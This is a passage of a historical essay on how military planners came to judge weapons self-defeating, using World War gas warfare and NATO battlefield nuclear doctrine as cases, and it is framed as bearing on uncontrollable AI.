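# How security establishments came to see a weapon as self-defeating, and what this implies for uncontrollable AI

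## What makes a weapon self-defeating, and how to tell that planners changed their minds

A self-defeating weapon does more harm than good to the side that has it. When armies began to release poison gas in 1915, for example, the wind sometimes carried it back over their own trenches. Military planners have since judged other weapons self-defeating, including biological weapons and nuclear weapons meant for the battlefield, and have sometimes reversed that judgment. Some people now urge governments to judge uncontrollable AI the same way. Such an AI is capable enough to matter strategically, but its builders cannot reliably direct it or shut it down.

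Planners may never conclude that a weapon is self-defeating. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) describes an old expectation that the world eventually accepts every new weapon. American leaders in the 1950s expected this of nuclear weapons. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, told the National Security Council that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. Lieutenant General James Gavin, who promoted nuclear weapons for the battlefield, wrote in 1958 that they would "become conventional", partly because they were cheap and easy to handle. To explain how planners turn against a weapon, we have to establish what they came to believe instead and how an outsider can know that they believed it.

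### The strict sense and the wide sense

In the strict sense, a weapon is self-defeating if using it harms the user more than it helps, even if the enemy never responds. This harm, usually called blowback, comes from the weapon itself, as when fallout lands on the army that fired the shell or a germ spreads to the user's own population. In the wide sense, a weapon is self-defeating if using it, or merely owning it, leaves the owner worse off when enemy responses, imitation by other states and political damage are also counted.

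A simple sum keeps the two apart:

net gain from use = B − H − R − S

B is the weapon's military benefit, H is the harm it does to its user even if the enemy does not respond, and R is the harm from retaliation. S is the harm to the user when others follow its example and acquire the weapon, or when it loses support among allies and its own public. A weapon is self-defeating in the strict sense when H is greater than B, and in the wide sense when H + R + S is greater than B. Because R and S are never negative, any weapon that is self-defeating in the strict sense is also self-defeating in the wide sense. For a weapon that a state owns but does not use, B is the value of the threat and H is the risk of accidents at home.

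Nobody can measure these quantities in a common unit, and the sum is only a way to keep track of an argument. Much of the argument over any given weapon concerns H, which planners usually know only as a risk. If blowback has probability p and would do harm L, then H = p × L, and the weapon fails the strict test once p exceeds B/L. If the benefit is 10 and the harm would be 1,000, the weapon fails at any probability above one in a hundred. Two planners may agree on how bad blowback would be but disagree over whether its probability is one in fifty or one in five hundred. Further strikes bring less benefit once the main targets are gone, while the harm to the user's own side may keep growing, so a weapon can be worth using in small numbers but self-defeating in large ones. A commander who counts only harm to his own troops will also put H lower than a minister who is responsible for the civilians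 downwind as well.

Three other judgements look much the same from the outside, because each may leave the weapon in its depot. The numbers in this table are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| What the planner concludes | B | H | R | S | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defeating in the strict sense | 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Self-defeating in the wide sense, through imitation or lost support | 10 | 2 | 0 | 11 | −3 |
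| Deterred by the enemy's likely reply | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0 | −12 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Immoral, although it would pay | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, works through R. It makes using a weapon self-defeating in the wide sense, but only while the enemy can retaliate. If the enemy is disarmed, using the weapon becomes attractive again, whereas a weapon with H above B stays unattractive to use even against a helpless opponent. The owner of a deterred weapon also has a good reason to keep it, since it deters the other side in turn.

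A useless weapon, by contrast, achieves nothing but does no particular harm, so planners can drop it without alarm or leave it unused.

A planner's own moral objection is not part of the sum. Tannenwald finds that the core of the revulsion against nuclear weapons is the intuition that it is wrong to kill non-combatants and cause excessive destruction, and a planner who holds to that will refuse a weapon even when the sum favors it. Other people's moral objections do enter the sum, through S, because even a planner with no scruples may fear the revulsion of allies and voters. Officials mix these reasons. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis as suggesting that American caution with nuclear weapons may have owed more to moral and public-relations worries than to fear of escalation. If Gaddis is right, restraint that looks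 like a response to R was in good part a response to S and to conscience.

### Whose judgement counts

The security establishment makes these judgements. It consists of the military staffs, defence ministries, intelligence agencies and advisers who plan for war and shape leaders' decisions about weapons. A staff officer's paper ordinarily goes to the chiefs of the services, then to a defence minister, then to a president or prime minister, and people at each level can soften it or stop it. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, cites the political scientist Lloyd Etheredge on the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. Etheredge argued that the US government did not learn from the failure partly because subordinates ran a personal risk if they told the truth.

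Leaders have also given some advisers direct access, so that they don't have to persuade the offices in between. President Dwight Eisenhower had a standing committee of scientific advisers whose first members included the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi. Frank Jones of the US Army War College recounts in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* that in the early 1980s Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger set up a small strategy group whose director reported directly to him and to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

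Outsiders find it harder to influence weapons policy. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) uses case studies of American protest against nuclear testing and the arms race to show that protest could force arms control onto a government's agenda but had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began. Outsiders can also work through members of Congress, or supply analysis to officials who are already making the same argument inside government and losing.

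### A ladder of evidence

Planners seldom publish their reasons for changing their minds, and they sometimes have reasons to announce a change that has not happened. It helps to rank the evidence by what it would cost a government to produce it insincerely. Tannenwald looks for the nuclear taboo in discourse, institutions and behaviour. For the narrower matter of whether planners came to think a weapon self-defeating, a ladder with five rungs serves better, from weak to strong:

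1. **Public speeches.** A leader or general declares that the weapon endangers its owner. The words cost little, and the speaker can take them back.
2. **Private documents.** Minutes, memoranda and intelligence estimates record what officials told one another when they did not expect the public to read it.
3. **Doctrine and target plans.** Doctrine is the official account of how and when forces are to fight. A change here alters what officers train for and what they would do on the first day of a war.
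4. **Budgets.** A government that stops paying for production, crews and research gives up future options and makes enemies among those who lived off the money.
5. **Destroyed stockpiles.** After a state has burned or dismantled its weapons and closed the plants that made them, a successor who disagrees may need years to undo the decision.

A speech alone proves little, because the speaker may want to frighten one audience and soothe another. In a note, Nye contrasts two Soviet officers of 1965. General Talenskii wrote that there was "no more dangerous illusion" than the idea that thermonuclear war could still serve political ends. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that rejecting the possibility of victory in advance was harmful because it led to "moral disarmament" and fatalism. Someone who had read only Talenskii would have concluded that the Soviet army had given up on winning a nuclear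 war, while Rybkin alone would have suggested the opposite. Rybkin's objection also concerned the effect on morale, which leaves open whether victory was actually possible.

Denials should be read with the same care. Both sides denied using chemical weapons after the large attack in Syria in 2013, and Price (2013), a political scientist who has written a history of the norm against such weapons, argued that these denials strengthened the norm. They are good evidence of what the speakers thought the rest of the world would tolerate, but whoever fired the weapons evidently did not think them self-defeating in the strict sense.

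Private papers are better evidence than public statements, though their writers also want to impress their readers, and a minister's memorandum may never reach the people who draw up the target lists. Changes in doctrine or budget show that a state gave up a weapon, but not why. A ministry may cancel a weapon because it has a better one or because the money ran out. Even the destruction of a stockpile can mislead, since a state may destroy one in public and build another in secret. The strongest cases are therefore those in which officials first argue in private papers that the weapon would harm their own side, and the doctrine or budget changes afterwards.

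### Four explanations of why planners change their minds

Political scientists explain such changes in several ways. These explanations can all be partly true of the same case, but they predict different things.

One school explains planners' changes of mind as learning, which Levy defines as a change of belief, or of confidence in a belief, that comes from observing and interpreting experience. The new belief need not be correct, and Levy stresses that inferences from experience often influence policy far more than the ordinary rules of evidence would warrant. The psychologist Tetlock distinguishes five uses of the word "learning" in work on foreign policy, some of them incompatible. Nye applied the idea to American and Soviet leaders and found different degrees of learning in five areas: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other states,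 the stability of the arms race, and the make-up of the forces meant to deter. If learning explains a change of mind, the change should follow an experience, such as an accident, a weapons test or a vivid exercise, and be greatest among the people who went through it. However, Jones, in the War Room article, holds that the deepest learning happens in individuals, and that organisations change their routines only if those in authority push them to.

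People can also draw different lessons from the same experience. Knopf separates factual learning, about what nuclear weapons physically do, from inferential learning, about what follows for policy. From the same facts, some people have concluded that states must abolish the weapons, others that forces should give neither side a reason to strike first, and still others that superiority is worth having. *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* (Khan and Jacobs, 2014) also distinguishes simple learning, which changes only the means to a goal, from learning that changes the goal itself. For example, an army that finds its gas drifting back may learn to lower H by firing the gas in shells from farther away, without giving up the weapon.

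A different account emphasises the people who interpret the evidence. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical programme. Haas argued that leaders who cannot estimate a problem's consequences turn to experts, who interpret the problem and so help to define the state's interest, and that the experts' influence lasts if they gain posts inside the administration. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced this sequence in nuclear arms control. American specialists developed theories of how two nuclear powers might limit their forces to make war less likely. The US government adopted these ideas as its negotiating position,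 they spread to the Soviet Union, and the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles embodied them.

If this account is right, the argument should appear in expert analysis before it appears in official papers, and should fade where its advocates lose office. Haas concedes that power limits what experts can do. He also concedes that in at least one case in the same volume, the economic settlement after the Second World War, experts' agreement had influence only on matters removed from day-to-day politics. Few matters are more political than a major weapon, so Adler's case is a hard test for the theory and counts in its favour.

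The taboo explanation concerns what planners will not consider, rather than what they calculate. Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, and insists that the taboo is the belief that such use is wrong, not non-use itself. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone does not explain the non-use of either nuclear or chemical weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) calls the usual deterrence explanation "either wrong or incomplete". The theory predicts restraint even against an enemy that cannot retaliate. It also predicts that speeches and public attitudes will change early while arsenals remain, because the taboo prohibits use but allows nuclear powers to own the weapons and prepare to use them.

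Sceptics answer that such a taboo is hard to distinguish from prudence, because everyone has a selfish reason to keep a clear line against using weapons that are so destructive and have no defence against them. Tannenwald replies that a tentative taboo had already emerged before the strategic stalemate of the 1960s, under pressure from a popular movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb, and that the US government resisted it. This timing is a good argument against R as the whole explanation, but a weaker one against H, because a weapon can harm its own user even without a stalemate.

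In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro compared how Britain and Germany kept or broke limits on submarine warfare, the bombing of cities and the use of gas in the Second World War. He traced much of the difference to each military's organisational culture, meaning its settled ideas about the right way to fight. A service tends to plan around weapons that suit its culture and discount evidence against them, while neglecting weapons that don't, even where they might help. Material interests add to this bias, because budgets and careers grow up around weapons already in service. Adler's notes include a small example of the attitude: most senior American officers thought the arms-control theories "odd", since the theories seemed to imply that Soviet forces should perhaps not be targets at all. Legro's account implies that evidence that a weapon harms its own user has a modest effect.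 Such evidence would sway a service that already disliked the weapon, but a service that had built its war plans on the weapon would resist until somebody above it gave the order.

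## Poison gas, 1915–1945

Poison gas is a good test of these explanations, because European armies used it heavily in one world war and hardly at all in the next. By 1939 they had deadlier gases and better ways to deliver them. They also remembered what gas had done to their own men.

### What the trenches taught

By the end of 1914 the armies in France and Belgium faced each other from trenches that neither side could break through. The historian Simon Jones explains in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* that chemicals ranked high among the proposed ways to break the deadlock. Germany, France and Britain had all researched them before the war, although they had signed agreements at The Hague against their use. On 22 April 1915 German troops north of Ypres, in Belgium, released 150 tonnes of chlorine from cylinders in their front line and let it drift towards the French.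 The defenders fled and left a gap about four miles wide, but the German command had not foreseen such an effect and had too few reserves to exploit it. The Hague declaration of 1899 had banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and the Germans maintained that a cylinder was not a projectile. Herbert Asquith, the British prime minister, privately told the king that they might be right, but his government still prepared to retaliate with gas.

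Gas released from cylinders goes wherever the wind takes it, as the British found at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September 1915. Their plan called for 5,100 cylinders holding 140 tons of chlorine, enough to overwhelm the primitive German masks. Troops opened the cylinders at 5.50 a.m., forty minutes before the infantry was to attack. According to History of War's *Battle of Loos, 25 September-14 October 1915*, much of the gas hung between the lines or drifted back over the British. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* puts British gas casualties at 2,632. In a letter held by the National Army Museum, Second Lieutenant George Grossmith told his fiancée that the gas had kept him from seeing his landmarks in the German line. Yet the first assault broke into the German positions, and commanders could blame the later failure on poor supply and late reinforcements. At nearby Hulluch in April 1916, the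 Germans' own gas blew back on them, and they suffered roughly 1,500 gas casualties, against 1,260 on the British side.

Both armies kept using gas but looked for ways to release it farther from their own men. From 1916 they fired it in shells, and the British also used the Livens projector, a steel tube dug into the ground that threw a 30-pound load of gas up to a mile. These methods reduced H, the harm to the user, but did not eliminate it. Mustard gas, which the German army introduced in July 1917, burns the skin and lingers on whatever it touches, so it could also hamper the army that used it if that army wanted to advance over the same ground.

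Masks reduced the benefit of using gas. French factories made about 29 million of a single model. Chemists responded with phosgene, which is far more toxic than chlorine, and then with mustard gas, against which a mask alone gives little protection. Even so, *Chemical weapons in World War I* reports that gas became less effective in the later stages of the war while its use grew.

Estimates of gas casualties in the First World War differ widely. Faith (2016), in *Gas Warfare*, gives 496,000 killed and wounded for the countries with dependable data. Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* gives 1,296,853, including 91,198 deaths, but more than a third of that total comes from a single Russian figure. Even the higher total is only 3 to 3.5 per cent of all casualties in the war. Gas disabled many more men than it killed. On Spartacus Educational's figures, about one British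 gas casualty in 23 died. Patton (2026), in *The Chemistry of World War I Gas*, calls the treatment of survivors a significant drain on manpower.

Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, finds that mainstream British officers came out of the First World War disliking gas. They resented the civilian chemists who interfered in their work, the privileges of the special gas companies, and the way gas complicated the battlefield. But this dislike did not amount to a judgement that gas was self-defeating in the strict sense of hurting its user more than the enemy. By the end of the war, a quarter of the artillery shells that both sides fired contained chemicals (von Hippel 2022), and armies would not have used gas on that scale if they had believed it did them more harm than good.

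### A ban on use, with stockpiles behind it

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not provide for inspections or penalties, and states could still make and store these weapons. Britain and France reserved the right to reply in kind, which in practice turned the Protocol into a promise not to use gas first. The United States signed the Protocol, but the Senate did not approve it until the 1970s.

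Governments kept stockpiles because they did not trust other signatories to keep their word. An ordinary chemical industry could switch to war gases fairly easily, and British intelligence believed that nearly all the signatories were working on offensive weapons. In 1920 a British committee of soldiers and scientists had already warned that a country unprepared for gas risked "sudden and irretrievable disaster". It added that nobody could study defence without studying attack. The Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes Winston Churchill's statement of the resulting policy in September 1940: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". The same reasoning persisted after the war, and the United States kept its chemical weapons when it gave up biological ones in 1969.

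Stockpiles of poison gas grew large. American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* puts wartime production at about 135,000 tons in the United States, 70,000 in Germany, 40,000 in Britain and 7,500 in Japan.

Gas stockpiles could also harm their owners without being used. In December 1943 German bombers raided the Italian port of Bari and set fire to an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. By von Hippel's account, the mustard injured at least 617 Allied servicemen, killing 83 of them, and caused an unknown number of civilian casualties. The Allies kept the cause secret, so doctors did not at first know what they were treating. The Allies still did not get rid of their gas after the raid.

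### Why the gas stayed in store

Julian Lewis, a British member of parliament who has written a history of military planning in the 1940s, argues in *Churchill and Gas* (2013) that mutual deterrence alone kept the two sides from starting gas warfare, and that the Protocol had almost no effect. His best evidence comes from Germany, which had secretly developed tabun, a nerve agent that kills through the skin as well as the lungs. In May 1943 Hitler discussed using gas against the Soviet army with Otto Ambros, a chemist at the firm I. G. Farben. Ambros advised against it because the Allies could make more gas. When Hitler objected that only Germany had tabun, Ambros persuaded him that the Allies also knew of it and could make more of it than Germany could.

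Ambros was wrong, since the Allies had no nerve agents. Von Hippel suggests that Ambros had misread a silence in American scientific journals, where censors were withholding work on the insecticide DDT. Lewis thinks it highly probable that Hitler would have used nerve gas if he had known the Allies had none. That is harder to establish, because Germany had other reasons not to use it. Gas had temporarily blinded Hitler in 1918, and German experts doubted that gas would add much to the effect of their missiles. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, also points to early victories without gas and a growing shortage of raw materials.

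Moral and legal restraint had more effect in Washington than in London. President Franklin Roosevelt declared in June 1943 that the United States would never use gas first, and his known opposition discouraged some military planners from seriously considering it. In Britain the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed in June 1940 to spray German troops with gas if they landed on British beaches. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, has published extracts from the replies. Major General Henderson, of Dill's own staff, wrote that "some of us would begin to wonder whether it really mattered which side won". The Director of Home Defence objected that Britain would throw away the moral advantage of keeping its pledges for "a minor tactical surprise", and that retaliation would be very serious on such a crowded island. It is hard to say which of these reasons weighed most with him. Churchill sided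 with Dill, and the air force prepared squadrons to spray the beaches. A German landing might well have ended British restraint despite the Geneva Protocol.

Legro's own explanation is that gas did not suit the way either side wanted to fight. German doctrine relied on fast armoured thrusts, but gas slowed movement, clogged supply lines and needed central control in an army that left decisions to junior commanders. The Royal Air Force did not want gas to displace the explosives and incendiaries on its bombers. The navy had no use for gas in battles between ships, as the Naval Staff reported in the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Chemical Warfare* (1941).

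Legro tests this by looking at accidents. In August 1940 twelve German bombers hit London by mistake, and Churchill sent about a hundred aircraft against Berlin the next day. British airmen had built their service around bombing and were already pressing for more of it. Incidents with gas did not escalate like this. When Polish defenders killed several Germans with mustard gas at a bridge in 1939, the German command assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 the German army received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and set them aside, although twelve of its soldiers had mustard wounds.

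Fear of retaliation could also explain much of this silence, since a government that dreads a gas war will not look for a reason to start one. Legro replies that the British chiefs refused to accept evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China even in 1944, when Japan could no longer retaliate against India. But Germany could still have retaliated in Europe, and an American general, Thomas Handy, rejected the use of gas in the Pacific for that reason while the Allies were preparing to land in France. The two explanations also support each other, because officers who expect little from a weapon need only a modest fear of retaliation to leave it alone. The British chiefs argued roughly this way when Churchill made them set out their reasons.

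### Churchill's minute of July 1944

A week after the Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944, Germany began to attack London with V-1 flying bombs. British intelligence expected a larger weapon, the V-2 rocket, to follow. Officials estimated that its warhead would weigh three to seven tons, though it actually weighed one, and feared up to 4,000 civilian casualties from each missile (Jones and Lewis, *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs*, 1987).

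On 6 July Churchill sent a four-page minute to General Hastings Ismay, who represented him on the Chiefs of Staff Committee. He wanted "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas, mainly mustard, would benefit Britain. He would use it only if it were life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. He called it absurd to consider morality and asked for a study by sensible people, not "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists". He reasoned that the Germans had not used gas in Normandy only because they feared retaliation, and that Britain could probably deliver twenty tons for every ton they delivered. In effect, he estimated that R, the harm from retaliation, would be small.

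On 18 July Churchill put a narrower idea to the committee on the V-weapons, which was to threaten Germany with gas to deter the rockets. R. V. Jones, the air ministry's head of scientific intelligence, who was present, recalled that some members spoke firmly against it and none in favour. A week later Churchill demanded the full study within three days.

The Chiefs of Staff advised against using gas, but they did not cite a lack of means. They listed some sixty German cities as targets, and Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, calculated that the air force had enough mustard gas to contaminate 900 square miles.

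| What the Chiefs of Staff argued | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| Gas would take aircraft away from ordinary bombing, which worked better | Small benefit (B) |
| The German police state could hold down a gassed population as it had a bombed one | Small benefit (B) |
| Gas could slow the Allies' own advance through France | Blowback (H) |
| It would cost the Allies the goodwill of civilians and partisans in occupied countries | Lost support (S) |
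| Germany would reply against Britain, with London as the main target | Retaliation (R) |
| Germany might use gas elsewhere in Europe or mistreat Allied prisoners | Retaliation (R) |
| The British public would resent a gas attack that its own government had provoked | Retaliation and lost support (R and S) |

Only the slower advance counts as blowback, and German gas might have caused part of that delay. Retaliation mattered much more. Ismay conceded that Britain could drop far more gas than Germany, but he did not think this advantage was decisive, because the British public, unlike the German public, was free to complain. In this assessment, gas was a weapon of doubtful value whose use was deterred by the threat of retaliation.

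The chiefs added a short review of anthrax that Churchill had not asked for, and found that Britain would not have adequate stocks until well into 1945. They did consider blowback when it mattered. In September 1945 they warned ministers, in a passage quoted by Jones and Lewis, that an island made an ideal target for germ weapons because the attacker need not fear that the disease would spread back to him.

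Churchill gave way on 29 July. He wrote that he was "not at all convinced" but could not resist "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Lewis observes that the parsons had no part in the report, which left out moral considerations. Churchill had only postponed the idea, since he also asked the chiefs to raise it again if things got worse.

### Enemies who could not reply

Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China from 1937. Neither victim could retaliate with gas. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy, contrasts these attacks with the Axis powers' restraint towards opponents who had gas of their own. Japan provides the clearest comparison. Japanese orders from July 1944, which American troops captured on Leyte in the Philippines, forbade units to use gas munitions without special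 permission, so that the Allies would have no excuse to retaliate. Neither blowback nor the Geneva Protocol can explain why Japan used gas in China but withheld it from the Americans.

The Allies also came close to using gas against an enemy that could do little to retaliate in kind. After heavy American losses at Tarawa in late 1943, the head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service asked to use gas because Japan could not retaliate. Handy refused because he feared Germany would. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and within three weeks General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, was proposing to "drench" Japanese defenders with gas, possibly mustard. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in the Pacific, saw no reason to wait. Army planners noted that Japan had little gas and no command of the air. The generals also seemed unworried about harming their own troops. The historian Barton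 Bernstein suggests in *Poison Gas* that this may be because they meant to drop the gas from aircraft well before the infantry went in.

With both H and R low, the remaining obstacles were political and moral. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, reminded Marshall that Roosevelt had ruled out first use, and the planners thought the Allies might object. The navy and the air force preferred their own plans for defeating Japan. Marshall called gas useful but never necessary. He apparently did not take the proposal to President Harry Truman before Japan surrendered in August.

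## Nuclear weapons for the battlefield, 1955–1991

Unlike gas, nuclear weapons seemed necessary to Western planners of the early 1950s, who saw no other way to hold Western Europe against a larger Soviet army. In February 1952 the members of NATO, the alliance founded in 1949 by the United States, Canada and ten European states, agreed to raise 96 divisions by 1954. Pedlow explains in *NATO Strategy documents 1949-1969* that they could not meet this goal financially or politically. Nuclear weapons looked like a cheap substitute for the missing troops. In October 1953 the Eisenhower administration decided that in a war it would consider them "as available for use as other weapons". Besides large bombs for Soviet cities, these included weapons that planners called tactical, which were for military targets in the area of fighting.

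The first thorough study of the idea went against it. General Matthew Ridgway, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, reported in July 1953 that a nuclear war would take more troops, not fewer, because it would kill so many of them. The finding did little harm to his career, and he went home to head the US Army. His successor, General Alfred Gruenther, set up a group to study the question again. In a paper called MC 48, the alliance's military chiefs concluded that they could stop a Soviet invasion only by using nuclear weapons immediately, even if the Soviet army used none. NATO governments approved the paper in December 1954 despite Ridgway's finding, but kept the final decision to use the weapons for themselves.

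### Two shocks in 1955

In 1955 NATO's air forces rehearsed nuclear war, using real aircraft and imaginary bombs, in an exercise named Carte Blanche. It ran from 20 to 27 June and involved about 3,000 aircraft, according to official Canadian records reproduced in C&E Museum's *1 Air Division*. Rawnsley's *A 1955 War Game Was NATO's First Glimpse Into the Nuclear Abyss* describes how umpires told each air base when a bomb had landed, how far away, and what damage it had done. Belgian, British and Dutch forces played the Soviet attackers, while American, Canadian and French forces defended. The exercise was fought largely over West Germany, which had joined the alliance only in May. West Germany took no part because it had no air force yet, as the Bundeswehr's *Air Defender 23 and its predecessors* notes.

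The two sides used 335 simulated weapons, 268 of which exploded in West Germany. The organisers estimated 1.7 million German dead and 3.5 million wounded. Air Commodore Peter Wykeham-Barnes, who briefed the press, said that an all-out atomic war would have "no winners and no losers". He also concluded that tactical nuclear war favoured the attacker, which was awkward for NATO because it had adopted the weapons to make up for its weakness in defence.

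Accounts of the public reaction conflict. Rawnsley describes fear, outrage and growing opposition to nuclear weapons in opinion polls, whereas *Kampf dem Atomtod*, a German account of the period, finds surprisingly little response among the population despite the press coverage. In either case, the casualty estimate mattered to German politicians because it showed how unevenly the alliance would share the harm. An American planner could accept the deaths as a consequence of defending Europe, but for a German they meant the loss of the country. The Carte Blanche estimate includes deaths from both sides' bombs, so it combines H, the harm that NATO's own weapons would do to its side, with R, the harm from the enemy's.

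West Germany responded by demanding more say over the weapons rather than their removal, and the alliance later created a Nuclear Planning Group in which the United States consulted its allies. In May 1957 NATO governments approved a new strategy, MC 14/2, in which they still counted on using nuclear weapons from the outset of a general war. They allowed for meeting small incursions without nuclear weapons, but declared that NATO had no concept of a limited war with the Soviet Union. The Dutch representative called this "too categorical" but gave way.

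British ministers received a worse estimate in secret. They had asked officials under William Strath, head of the Central War Plans Secretariat, what hydrogen bombs would do to Britain. Strath's report of March 1955 considered a Soviet attack with ten hydrogen bombs, mainly on large cities (Hall, 2026, *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation*). Each bomb would explode with the force of ten million tons of TNT, or ten megatons, about 500 times the force of the Nagasaki bomb. If the attack came without warning, the officials expected it to kill 12 million people and seriously injure 4 million, together nearly a third of the population.

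Wartime bombing had prepared officials for the idea of ruined cities, but they understood fallout much less well. Radioactive dust from a single bomb would fall over a distance of one to two hundred miles, and "virtually no part of a country as small as ours" would be free of the risk. The government could not afford shelters for everyone, so firms and householders would have to provide their own and stock them for about a week. Strath thought it very doubtful that Britain could go on fighting after an all-out attack.

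The report changed British plans. In *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb*, the cabinet secretary, Brook (1955), recorded the chiefs of staff's view that any future war in which an enemy attacked Britain would involve the hydrogen bomb. Departments should therefore stop home-defence work that would help only against smaller weapons. They should also drop plans for wartime arms production, since Britain could not serve as a supply base after such an attack. Brook advised against impressing the danger on the public until the government could tell people how to protect themselves.

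All this concerned Soviet bombs, so it was evidence about R. It gave ministers a reason to avoid war, but they could equally take it as a reason to own a deterrent. Over the next two years, according to Pedlow, Britain became the alliance's strongest advocate of saving money by relying almost completely on nuclear weapons.

### Flexible response

NATO changed its doctrine twelve years after Carte Blanche, only partly because of the German casualty figures. The threat to answer any serious attack with all-out nuclear war had also become hard to believe as the Soviet Union gained the means to destroy American cities. In December 1967 NATO adopted a new strategy, MC 14/3, which became known as flexible response. A companion document that NATO approved in 1969 lists three ways to answer an attack: direct defence, deliberate escalation and general nuclear response. In direct defence the alliance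 would try to beat the enemy at the level of fighting he had chosen. In deliberate escalation it would raise the level of violence in steps to persuade him to stop. The enemy could not know beforehand which of the three responses NATO would choose.

The new strategy made the use of nuclear weapons less automatic but did not remove them from the battlefield, and even direct defence could include them. A planning text from the time of the debate, reprinted in *Doctrines and Strategies of the Alliance*, describes the supply of tactical nuclear weapons as sufficient and recommends a better mix of types and better protection for them. Planners who thought the weapons self-defeating would not have asked for these improvements. The planners had come to doubt the threat of immediate all-out war, but they still hoped that a few nuclear explosions might end a war on tolerable terms. The American war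 game Proud Prophet tested that hope in 1983.

### Four scientists and a rumour

In Vietnam the United States was fighting an enemy without nuclear weapons, so fear of direct nuclear retaliation could not settle whether to use them. JASON, a group of university scientists, spent part of each summer advising the Pentagon on such problems. In *What is JASON?* (2003), the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a party in the spring of 1966 at which a senior officer with access to President Lyndon Johnson suggested that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". The scientists could not tell whether he was joking. In *An Insider's Account*, Deitchman remembers similar talk among military planners, who thought that "a few nukes" might permanently close the Mu Gia Pass. North Vietnam sent men and supplies through the pass into Laos and down the Ho Chi Minh Trail to the south, and conventional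 bombing had failed to close it.

Three physicists, Dyson, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, and a chemist, Robert Gomer, decided to study the matter and spent three man-months on it between them. In their secret report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967), they considered first what the United States could gain if it alone used the weapons, and then what would happen if the Soviet Union or China supplied some to the other side. They excluded attacks on cities and left out moral arguments, explaining that they wanted to keep to technical military analysis.

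Weinberg later explained more fully why the report omitted ethics, in a commentary for the Nautilus Institute, the research organisation that had obtained the report's release. He wrote that raising ethical issues would have cast doubt on the group's impartiality, and that any reader would feel as able as the group to judge them. He admitted that the conclusions were much what he had expected from the start. If he had expected different ones, he would not have helped to write the report, for the ethical reasons it left out. The four are therefore best seen as opponents of the weapon who set out to persuade by arithmetic, and they showed most of their calculations.

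### What American weapons could hit

The best evidence on killing troops with nuclear weapons came from two war games that the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC), which worked for the US Army, had played for an earlier project. The average nuclear strike in those games caused about 100 enemy casualties, and the American side would have needed several hundred strikes to defeat an army. But the imaginary enemy was fighting a large battle with tanks and artillery, while North Vietnamese soldiers and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the south, moved in small groups under the trees.

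American forces could seldom find such groups. In one field exercise, the crew of a two-seat Mohawk aircraft made eight flights at 180 knots, searching for an infantry company, a tank company, a missile site and other targets, and found none. The crew of a slower plane detected 31 per cent of 72 items. A larger explosion is of little use when the target's location is unknown. Dyson and colleagues added that the cumbersome procedure for authorising a nuclear strike would often give hit-and-run units time to leave.

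The weapon did have some good targets. Nuclear strikes would have quickly closed North Vietnam's ten working airfields. Bridges and anti-aircraft missile sites were also suitable, although accurate conventional missiles might soon do almost as well against bridges. Against troops in the open, conventional cluster bombs were better value for money.

The authors calculated that a few hundred large weapons could block all the mountain passes by flattening the forest across the trails. How long the trails stayed shut would depend on how fast people could cut through the trunks. The authors guessed that one man could clear ten feet a day. At that rate 50,000 men would clear about 95 miles of trail a day, and the authors estimated that they would reopen a substantial part of the network in a month or two. Further strikes would then achieve little, because "a tree can only be blown down once" and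 the fallen trunks would shelter anyone moving beneath them. If one man could clear only one foot a day, which the authors thought too low, the work would take a year or more and the weapon would look much more useful.

Fallout seemed to offer a longer-lasting barrier. For a man walking across a contaminated strip, the report's figures give approximately:

dose in rem = 60,000 × Y / (L × V × T^1.2)

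The rem is a unit of radiation dose. Y is the explosive yield from nuclear fission in megatons, L the length of the front in miles, V the man's speed in miles per hour, and T the number of days since the explosion. The depth of the strip does not affect the dose, because the same dust spread over a deeper strip is thinner but takes longer to cross. For a man walking at three miles an hour two weeks after the explosion, the dose is about 800 × Y/L.

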